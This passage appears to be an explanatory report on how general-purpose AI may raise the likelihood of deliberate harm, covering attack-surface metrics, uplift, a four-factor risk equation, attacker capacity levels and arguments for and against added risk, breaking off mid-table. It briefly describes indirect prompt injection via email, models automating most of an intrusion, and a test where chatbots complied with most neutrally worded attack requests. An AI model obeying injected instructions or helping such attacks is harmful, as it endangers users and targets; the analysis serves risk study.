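# How general-purpose AI raises the likelihood of harm by widening the attack surface and lowering barriers to misuse

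## What attack surface, barriers to misuse and likelihood mean

General-purpose AI is AI that can do many different kinds of task, such as writing software, translating a contract or operating a web browser. The term covers both models, including the large language models behind chatbots, and the systems that companies build on them. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that ChatGPT is a system because it combines a model with other components, such as a content filter. Tools this general are useful to fraudsters as well as accountants, and researchers who worry about deliberate harm describe two ways they could make such harm more likely. An organisation that connects AI to its email, files and payments gives attackers more places to try. A capable model may also let someone carry out an attack that they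 would otherwise lack the skill for.

Whether a wider attack surface and lower barriers to misuse make harm more likely, and by how much, depends on quantities that people often confuse: how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed, and how much harm each success causes.

### Attack surface

The idea of an attack surface comes from software security. In the early 2000s Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, wanted a way to tell whether a new release of Windows was safer than the one before. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, his 2003 paper with Pincus and Wing, proposed counting "attack opportunities", meaning features that are more likely than other features to be exploited, whether or not anyone yet knows of a flaw in them. Examples include an open network socket and an enabled guest account. Counting known bugs misses the ones nobody has found,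 and gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. Counting security bulletins doesn't account for how the customer has set up the machine.

They described the attack surface along three dimensions. "Targets and enablers" are the programs and data that an attacker wants to control or uses along the way, "channels and protocols" are the routes to them, and "access rights" determine who may do what once there. More targets, more channels or broader rights all make the surface larger. A typical email worm uses all three dimensions. It arrives in a message, a mail program or browser unpacks it, and an interpreter on the machine runs the unpacked code with the user's rights.

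Howard and his colleagues tried the measure on five versions of Windows, using 20 kinds of opportunity for attack. Windows Server 2003, as shipped, scored far lower than its predecessors. Turning on Microsoft's web server greatly raised the score of the older Windows NT 4.0 but raised that of Server 2003 only a little. The scores were always relative, comparing one system with another in the same environment and with the same attackers in mind.

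The current official definition, in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, keeps the idea but leaves out the counting. It describes an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For AI, it helps to add misuse to that list, because a person who persuades a chatbot to help with a crime uses the chat box as a point of attack without breaking into anything.

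A plain count treats every point of entry or exit alike. In *An Attack Surface Metric*, Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing (2011) instead weighted each point by dividing the damage an attacker could do through it by the effort needed to use it. They estimated damage from the privileges that a piece of code runs with, and effort from the access rights an attacker must already hold. They then added up the ratios separately for a system's methods (the routines that outsiders can call), its channels and its data. Code that runs with full administrator privileges therefore counts for much more if anyone on the internet can use it than if it requires an administrator's login.

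By that standard, an AI assistant that reads incoming email has a high weight. Any stranger can send a message, perhaps with instructions for the assistant hidden in it (a technique called indirect prompt injection), and the assistant may have the right to open files and send replies. The two effects of AI also interact under this metric. Manadhata and Wing measured effort by access rights, but if skill and time also count as effort, a tool that makes attacks easier increases the weight of every existing entry point without adding a new one.

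Neither version yields a probability. Howard and colleagues thought it an advantage that analysts need not assign probabilities to attacks, and they called their work only a first step. Heumann, Keller and Tuerpe (2010) wrote that if two otherwise equal systems face equal populations of attackers, the one with the smaller attack surface should, statistically, be less vulnerable. In practice, code quality, defences and users' habits can all hide this correlation. The assumption of equal attackers looks especially weak for general-purpose AI, because the technology adds entry points and also changes who attacks and how well.

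### Barriers, baselines and uplift

A barrier to misuse is anything an attacker must have or overcome to succeed, such as knowledge, hands-on skill, materials, money or time. General-purpose AI can lower some of these barriers more than others. A model can explain a technical paper in minutes, and one that runs code can do some of the work itself, but neither can supply a controlled chemical. Tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down, falls between these cases. Much of the disagreement about AI and weapons is over how much tacit knowledge an attack requires.

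Any claim that AI lowered a barrier needs a baseline, which is the level of risk or performance without the AI model in question. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than the same person could with other available tools, and marginal risk is the risk that the model adds beyond the baseline. Researchers measure uplift most directly by giving people a task, some with AI and some without, and comparing the results.

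The choice of baseline can determine how much uplift a study finds. Suppose a chatbot correctly explains how a toxin works. The uplift is large for a person with no other sources, but may be close to nothing for someone with a search engine and a university library. If a model of similar ability is already free to download, the new one may add little even when AI as a whole has added a lot. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline, which suits the question of how AI in general has changed risk. A company deciding whether to release one more model has a narrower question and needs a later baseline that includes the AI already available.

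Uplift also depends on the person. A novice, someone with little or no training in the field an attack requires, has the most to learn from a model but may still be far from success afterward. An expert may learn less but still save months of work. A large uplift on a knowledge test therefore does not by itself imply a large marginal risk, and estimating that risk requires the other terms below.

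### Likelihood, severity and severe incidents

Gipiškis and colleagues, following the EU's AI Act, define risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Keeping the two separate matters because expected harm combines them into a single figure. A certainty of ten deaths and a 1% chance of a thousand deaths have the same expected toll but call for different preparations. AI could easily raise either the probability or the severity of harm without changing the other.

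Likelihood means little without a specified kind of event and period of time. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's requirement that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. That is one event in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft, but a large fleet accumulates that many flight hours much sooner. "Unlikely" could be accurate for one plane in one year and wrong for the whole industry over a decade. People often confuse the two kinds of claim when they talk about AI.

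As for the kind of event, a severe incident is one that causes mass casualties or very large economic damage, and Californian law supplies numbers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before; it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to either of two outcomes from a single incident:

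- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The threshold of 50 people is a choice, and an earlier draft set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Since small attacks are generally more common than large ones, a lower threshold gives a higher likelihood for the same state of the world. Two forecasters who use different thresholds can therefore disagree on the likelihood while agreeing on everything else.

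The law also limits its definition to a list of conduct, which is narrower than the numbers suggest. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A $2 billion ransomware campaign in which a criminal gang closely directs a model would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, though most people would call the result severe. Events below the thresholds can also matter. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not reach a hacking episode involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, considered this a mistake. For estimating likelihood, it makes sense to use the two numerical thresholds without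 the list of conduct.

SB 53 also has a baseline test, which excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the public can already get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). A developer can therefore excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a textbook or website with similar information, but not by pointing to a competitor's chatbot that gives the same answer.

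### The four-factor equation

Murray and colleagues build their method on four factors, which multiply together:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

The first three factors give the expected number of successful attacks in a year, which determines likelihood. The last factor is severity. Published estimates base the values of these factors on past cases and expert judgement, but the structure is useful even without good numbers, because anyone using it to argue that "AI makes attacks easier" has to specify which factor has changed.

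Lower barriers affect the first three factors. They can bring in actors who had the motive but lacked the means, let each actor try more often because an attempt takes less time and money, and raise the chance that an attempt works. People often confuse making more attempts with having a higher chance of success. A model that writes a thousand passable phishing emails increases the number of attempts, while one that writes a single email good enough to fool a wary finance director increases the chance of success.

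A wider attack surface increases the number of attempts, because there is more worth trying, and the chance of success, because an attacker who fails at one point can turn to another. It also puts more targets within reach. The equation has no separate term for targets, so this effect is counted as more attempts or, where one compromised system opens the way to many others, as more harm per success. Lower barriers can also change harm per success, the fourth factor. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider, for example, whether AI help during an extortion attempt would lead to a larger ransom.

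An attack's chance of success is usually the product of the chances of its steps, because every step must go right. The step that most limits the overall chance is the bottleneck. If attackers already manage a step nine times in ten, perfecting it raises the overall chance by at most a ninth. If they manage another step only one time in a hundred, help with that step could multiply the overall chance many times over. An impressive demonstration of AI skill can therefore mean little for risk if the skill applies to a step that wasn't the bottleneck.

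As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 200 actors worldwide would attempt a certain kind of severe attack, that each makes 0.05 attempts a year (one every twenty years), and that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. That makes 10 attempts and 0.01 expected successes a year. If successes arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1%.

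If AI then triples the number of actors and doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, with everything else unchanged, there are 600 actors, with 30 attempts and 0.06 expected successes a year. The yearly chance of at least one success is 1 − exp(−0.06), or about 5.8%. The two fairly modest changes multiply, so the yearly chance rises nearly sixfold. Over ten years at these rates, the chance of at least one successful attack rises from about 10% to about 45%.

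Three years without an attack would be only weak evidence that the rate had not changed. Such a stretch would occur 84% of the time at the higher rate, compared with 97% of the time at the lower rate.

The second example, also invented, concerns the attack surface. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting through each entry point to an organisation that they try. With 10 entry points, the chance of getting through at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With 50, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. The chance rises because there are more entry points, even though each is as hard to get through as before.

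This calculation assumes that the points fail independently, which is doubtful with AI. If a company runs 50 assistants on the same underlying model, a trick may work on all of them or on none. In the extreme case, the 50 points behave as a single point and the chance of a break-in falls back to 1%. Shared weaknesses therefore make a break-in less likely but more damaging, because a trick that works compromises every assistant at the company at once, and perhaps those of every other customer of the same model.

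The calculation also assumes that the attacker tries every door. An attacker with time for only ten attempts has a 9.6% chance of success whether the building has ten doors or fifty. If software lets the same attacker try all fifty overnight, the chance rises to 39.5%. The two effects of AI can therefore multiply each other, because extra entry points matter most to attackers who now find it easier to try them.

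### Levels of attacker

The first example treated all actors as alike, but people brought in by a lower barrier are likely to be less able than those already there. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that AI doubles the original 200 actors' chance of success to 0.002, but that the 400 newcomers succeed only once in 2,000 attempts. Expected successes are then 0.03 a year, half the earlier result, and the yearly chance of at least one success is about 3%. A better estimate calculates expected successes separately for each ability group and adds the results.

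A common way to sort cyberattacks is by five operational capacity levels, which Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, drew up in 2024 for a study of how to protect AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and still uses them. Each level describes operations that are at most roughly as capable as the following resources would allow.

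| Level | People | Time | Budget | Who operates at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
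| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
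| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

The levels are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes the abilities of those below it. They describe operations, so one actor can appear at several levels. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5. In the four-factor equation, the number of attempts therefore falls steeply as the chance of success rises. The RAND researchers scored how feasible each attack method was at each level for a single operation against an average technology company. They warned that the chance of at least one success is higher where many such operations take place.

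Some barriers were already low. Nevo and colleagues mention a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and social engineering (tricking people into giving access), mainly because these rely on defenders' human and organisational failures. AI has less room to make such methods possible for new people, though it can still make them quicker and more frequent. By contrast, eight of the 38 methods in the 2024 study were probably out of reach for anyone below OC4, so a real increase in ability would make them possible for new people.

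The scale also makes the claim that AI lowers barriers more precise: AI would let an operation with the people and budget of one level perform like one at a higher level. The gaps between levels are uneven. From OC1 to OC2, the budget grows tenfold and the headcount stays at one, while from OC2 to OC3, the budget grows a hundredfold and the headcount rises to ten. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions such as running code to reach a goal, might do the work of the nine additional people. It would not by itself supply the "major preexisting cyberattack infrastructure" that the definition of OC3 also includes. OC4 and OC5 add legal cover and the interception of communications, which come with being a state.

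The scale is much less useful outside computing. Its budgets and team sizes come from hacking, where the work is mostly digital and attackers often lose little when an attempt fails. An attack with a pathogen needs a laboratory, materials and people with laboratory experience, and a team with an OC3 budget might have none of them.

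## The case that lower barriers make severe incidents more likely

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected progress in AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks unless adequate defences developed. The report followed a 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

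### Three effects on threats

They derived the first effect, the expansion of existing threats, from a few properties of AI systems. A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. It is scalable if extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times. AI also spreads easily, since other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. When an efficient system spreads, more people can carry out a given attack. If the system is also scalable, those who already could can attack more often, and targets that used to be too much trouble become worth attacking. These changes increase two terms in the four-factor equation, the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor.

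Their main example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to a particular victim while posing as a friend or colleague. Picking the victim, researching their contacts and writing a plausible message takes skilled labour. If software does part of that work, more people can attempt it, including people who don't speak the victim's language.

Brundage and colleagues also thought AI might make people more willing to attack, because an attacker who acts through a machine is harder to trace and doesn't have to look at the victim. They pointed out that even military drone operators, who watch their targets on a screen, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, so removing even that contact could make attackers much more willing.

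The second effect is new threats, some of which arise because AI can do things that people can't. Most people cannot imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team could steer every drone in a large swarm by hand. Other new threats come from weaknesses in AI systems themselves. For example, a self-driving car may misread a slightly altered stop sign.

The third effect is a change in the character of attacks. Attackers have had to give up some volume to make each attempt more likely to succeed. Generic phishing makes money despite very low success rates because the sender can reach so many people. Spear phishing works better but takes too much labour to do in bulk. AI weakens this trade-off, so Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to become more effective and more precisely targeted without becoming rarer. They also expected attacks to be harder to trace and to exploit flaws in AI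 more often. The weaker trade-off matters for likelihood because the number of attempts and the chance of success can rise together.

OpenAI's researchers made a similar point about their own product in the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Many harmful activities, such as phishing and disinformation, depend on people who can write well, so a model that writes well could lower the barriers to these activities and make them more effective.

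Most of this concerns fraud, hacking and propaganda, where attackers are already numerous. Mass-casualty attacks are different because so few people attempt them, and the argument for expecting more of them is about numbers.

### The argument from numbers

Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and very few know how. Doing it takes both the wish and the ability. While the ability is rare, there may be nobody who has both, but as the ability spreads, the number of people who do grows even if nobody's wishes change.

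The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), used an alternative history of the atomic bomb to illustrate how lower barriers could make severe incidents more likely. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagined a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Governments could try to suppress the physics or confiscate the glass, but the knowledge would spread, and Bostrom thought that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to "see what would happen" would destroy many cities.

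He called the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". In his view, the danger depends on how many of them have the means to do it. If any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting such destruction, it almost follows from the law of large numbers that a big enough group of people with the means will include some who do. If one person in ten million would use a city-destroying weapon, a group of 1,000 people with the means has about a one in 10,000 chance of including such a person. A group of a billion would include about 100 of them.

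The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still devastate civilisation. Bostrom imagined a semi-skilled team of five who could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, and thought most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could, in a year, make a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, he expected civilisation to last only a few more years. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. That is far worse than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's law, and the argument that lower barriers make severe incidents more likely doesn't depend on harm so extreme.

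Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned a similar idea into a model with two quantities. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. If they act independently and the first use is final, then:

chance of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

median survival time ≈ 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years

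John Sotos, a physician, put E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how high biotechnology might push it, he searched the medical research database PubMed for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If new discoveries gave 10,000 people the ability to cause disaster, and each had a one in ten million chance of using it in any year, the median survival time would be about 700 years. The chance of disaster within the first ten years would still be 1%. If a million people had the ability, keeping the ten-year risk at or below 1% would require each to have less than a one in a billion chance of using it per year, which Sotos called "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

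Sotos had no data from which to estimate P, so those values are only illustrations. The model also assumes that a weapon always works once someone uses it, but real attackers often fail. E × P therefore combines the first three factors of the four-factor equation and sets the chance of success to one. The factors still multiply without these simplifications, so if the number of capable people rises a hundredfold, the yearly chance that each of them succeeds in an attack has to fall a hundredfold to keep the risk the same. Spreading the ability does nothing to make people more restrained, but better defences could make up the difference, and Sotos suggested developing them alongside the technology.

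Neither argument depends on AI. Bostrom worried about synthetic biology, and Sotos counted trained scientists. AI is relevant to both because it could increase the number of capable people without anyone having to train them.

### What is different about general-purpose AI

Earlier tools also lowered barriers, but usually one at a time. Translation software helps with language, and a ready-made hacking kit helps with one kind of break-in. A single general-purpose model can help someone plan, research, write, translate, program and check their work.

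This breadth matters most for attacks with several steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 20% chance of success. A tool that raises one of them to 30% makes the whole attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed, while a tool that raises all five makes it about 7.6 times as likely. The attacker also doesn't need to know in advance which step is the bottleneck. The advantage disappears if the bottleneck is getting a controlled material.

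Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions and explain the sentence that a particular reader failed to understand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes how AI systems combine complex information from the internet and tailor advice to a specific activity. Some can do this in real time through audio and video.

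Help with finding errors may matter more than explanations, because people usually get stuck when a procedure that looked clear on paper doesn't work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They treat this as evidence that models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. But the study tested the ability to diagnose problems, and someone with the correct diagnosis may still lack the manual skill to carry out the fix.

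Finally, AI agents can do some of the work. According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a computer intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Automation lowers costs and reduces the need for accomplices, who may lose their nerve or go to the police. However, an attacker who uses a company's model runs the risk that the company may be monitoring its use.

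### Novices and experts

AI might lower barriers by helping novices do what experts can already do, in which case the worst possible attack stays the same but more people can attempt it. It might also extend what experts can do, so that they succeed more often or cause more harm even if the number of capable people hardly changes.

Brundage and colleagues imagined self-aiming rifles that would give an unskilled shooter the ability of a trained sniper, and they also expected AI to exceed the best human performance at some tasks. In a more recent example of the second effect, researchers used a specialised AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch. Bengio and colleagues call it the first case of AI design at the scale of a whole genome, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. Such tools mainly help people who can test the results, since many AI-generated designs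 fail. Chat interfaces now let less skilled people use some of these tools, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

US policy has reflected the same distinction. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined "dual-use foundation models" as large, broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. The definition, which the telecommunications agency NTIA reproduces, gives examples of dangerous tasks. These include "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful offensive cyber operations. The cyber example doesn't mention non-experts, so a model that helped only specialists could match it but not the weapons example. The EU's later code of practice for general-purpose AI also refers to barriers to entry.

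President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Executive Order 14409 of 2026 contains some similar tasks, though its oversight of advanced models is voluntary.

Whether AI adds more risk by helping novices or by helping experts depends on how many people are in each group and how close they already are to success. Suppose that 1,000 novices and 10 experts each make one attempt. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from one in a million to one in 10,000, the novices' expected successes rise by about 0.1. If it raises an expert's chance from 1% to 5%, the experts' expected successes rise by 0.4. The experts add more risk here, even though AI multiplies a novice's chance by 100 and an expert's by only 5. With 10,000 novices, the novices would add more. The argument from numbers is therefore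 mostly about novices, and someone who rejects it may still have reason to worry about experts.

### Whether the people who want to attack lack the ability

The simplest version of the argument treats the wish to cause mass harm as independent of the ability. Bostrom's calculation, for instance, is about a randomly selected person. But people with advanced training are not a random sample, and they could be more or less likely than others to want to cause mass harm.

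People with advanced training may be less likely to intend violence. Those who spend ten years becoming biologists tend to have careers, colleagues and a lot to lose. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and one of Brundage's co-authors in 2018, wrote about individual attackers in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In passages quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes most of them as disturbed and unpredictable, and suggests that the unskilled ones might gain most from AI that made mass killing much easier.

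If he is right, treating ability and willingness to attack as independent understates the danger. Suppose one trained biologist in 100 million would carry out a mass-casualty attack, compared with one layperson in ten million. Extending the ability from 100,000 biologists to ten million laypeople would increase the number of capable people about a hundredfold, but the expected number who are both willing and able would rise about a thousandfold, from 0.001 to about 1.

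The relationship can also run the other way, because some people acquire a skill in order to attack. Amodei acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. In Sotos's model, a single person who learns the technology specifically to end civilisation has a P of 1, and survival time falls to zero. Attackers this determined might acquire the skill without AI, so a chatbot would save them time but add fewer new attackers than the simple calculation implies. The argument therefore requires only that a lack of skill currently stops some people who want to cause mass harm, even if skill and motive aren't strictly independent.

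More people may be willing to attempt a severe attack than the number of committed terrorists suggests. An attack that requires years of study also requires a motive that lasts for years, and it gives friends or police time to notice. If the same attack took a weekend, a brief crisis might be motive enough. But impulsive people are likely to make more mistakes and attract attention, so they would be less likely to succeed.

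A common objection is that so few people want to cause mass harm that giving more people the ability hardly matters. The objection has some support, since millions of people could drive a heavy vehicle into a crowd and almost none do. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), replying to Bostrom in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is also sceptical that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction.

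Defenders of the argument reply that vehicle attacks are rare but do happen, and that a severe incident needs only one success. Bostrom adds that both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Both groups already had considerable resources, including money and members, as well as the wish to cause harm.

The reply shows that the risk is above zero, but not how large it is. Suppose that AI gives a million more people some ability to attempt a mass-casualty attack, and that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If one in 100,000 of them tries each year, there are ten attempts and the yearly chance of at least one success is about 1%. If only one in 100 million tries, the chance is about 0.001%. The thousandfold difference comes from the assumption about intent. The law of large numbers makes an attack likely only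 if there are enough capable people to offset how few would try and how rarely attempts succeed. Bostrom called his own hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it was false.

The other condition is that a lack of skill is what holds attackers back. Some may instead lack materials, fear capture or find a gun sufficient. For biology, trials in which novices attempt laboratory work are directly relevant to this question. The condition seems more likely to hold for cybercrime, because Bengio and colleagues report that underground markets now sell AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires, and people would be unlikely to buy them if skill were no obstacle.

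### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems can "lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm" with biological and chemical weapons. But they see substantial uncertainty about how much the overall risk has risen, since an attacker must still acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This precaution shows the limits of the companies' tests as well as the growing ability of their models.

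There is more evidence on crime and hacking. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but could not establish whether this had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. A rise in reported attacks could also reflect better detection. They judged AI very likely to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, while its role in data and password theft appeared limited. So far, they wrote, AI had mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, which supports the first of Brundage's three effects much better than the second.

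Their evidence predates December 2025, so it does not cover 2026 models. The central warning of the July 2026 *Preliminary Report* by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

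## The case that the added risk is small

Sceptics rarely deny that a chatbot can help a criminal, but they argue that the help adds little to what the criminal could already do, or that nobody has shown that it adds much. A test may show that a model can write malware, but it doesn't show who would use the malware, what they would have used otherwise, or what might still stop them.

### The marginal-risk framework

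The best-known method for making this case came out of a debate about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of such a model can't recall it and usually can't see what people do with it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much risk of deliberate misuse these models add, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They adapted six steps from the way security specialists analyse threats:

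1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Individual hackers, small groups or states could use AI to automatically find software flaws to exploit. Much of that risk already existed, because attackers have long used fuzzers (programs that feed a piece of software odd inputs until something breaks) and free toolkits such as Metasploit. Defenders also already had to worry about every flaw, since an attacker needs only one that works. Organisations already defend themselves by layering protections, running the same tools on their own systems and paying outsiders who report bugs.

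At the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models. A closed model might not be much safer, since its provider would struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security engineer doing the same. At the fifth step, they noted that language models were already helping defenders to test more code and to explain malware. They concluded that the marginal risk was low. At the sixth step, they said this conclusion depends on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence.

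The same framework gave the opposite answer for fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make these with Photoshop, but they can now adapt an open image model to a specific victim, and non-experts can then run the adapted model on an ordinary laptop. Victims had already suffered harm, and nobody could withdraw the models.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis in six too incomplete to show, by itself, an increase in risk. For biological weapons, for example, they pointed out that information about dangerous pathogens is also on the internet, and cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over internet access in finding it. They did not claim that the six studies were wrong, or that there is good evidence of no added risk, which would be a much stronger claim.

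The idea spread to industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

### What attackers would have done anyway

The substitution argument is that criminals who adopt AI might have attacked anyway with the tools they had, so a count of attacks involving AI can greatly overstate how many AI caused. Suppose police count 1,000 frauds committed with a chatbot in a year. If 900 of the fraudsters would otherwise have used a template, AI added 100 frauds. Substitution can still add some risk, because a fraudster who saves an afternoon may use that time to target a second victim, and better messages may make each attempt more likely to succeed.

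Reported phishing did not surge after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) pointed out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that one might have expected it to. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a company that gave away web domain names. If losing free domain names reduced phishing that much, writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. Some scammers may not want better emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply.

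They acknowledged that criminals might be adopting AI slowly. Bengio and colleagues have since judged that AI very likely contributed to a rise in phishing. The early figures are therefore good evidence against a sudden surge but weak evidence against a gradual rise.

Skilled hackers also have substitutes for AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. Anyone could download them, and they became core tools for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that past changes like this were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. In a 2026 consultation, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also saw parallels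 with the late 1990s and early 2000s, but judged that the stakes are higher now because societies depend far more on digital infrastructure and AI's cyber abilities are advancing much faster.

### What a capability test leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work at Cisco, had a broader complaint about how researchers measure cyber risk. A conventional risk assessment identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark, meaning a standard test of a model's ability, identifies the hazard but provides only part of the estimate of how often it will occur, and it doesn't estimate the consequences.

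Their cautionary case is the adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that an AI system misreads it. One founding paper on the subject has more than 7,700 citations in image classification alone. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking absence of documented cases in which criminals had used the mathematical version of the technique to cause harm in working systems. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

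To show what a fuller assessment would add, they studied attackers who ask an ordinary chatbot for help. They wrote 100 requests based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Each request used neutral language to ask for help with one small task, such as searching part of a Linux system for passwords. They gave the requests to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ran the test five times.

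The models complied with 90–99% of the requests and answered 33–55% correctly. When the researchers stated the malicious purpose openly, compliance fell to 64–81%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda then considered seven factors beyond this capability test. The first four in the table affect how often attackers would use the help, and the other three affect how much harm would follow.

| Factor | Judgement on chatbot help for attackers |
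|---|---|
| Cost | No significant reduction |
| Scale | Somewhat faster work, but no dramatic increase in the number of targets |
| Accessibility | Moderately lower barrier, but complete novices still cannot carry out a whole attack |
| Evading defences | No reason to expect a change |
| Type of attacker | Appeals to a broad range, including advanced groups |
| Novelty | Speeds up existing techniques and adds no new kind of attack |
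| Number of attackers | No substantial increase, because using the answers takes technical knowledge |

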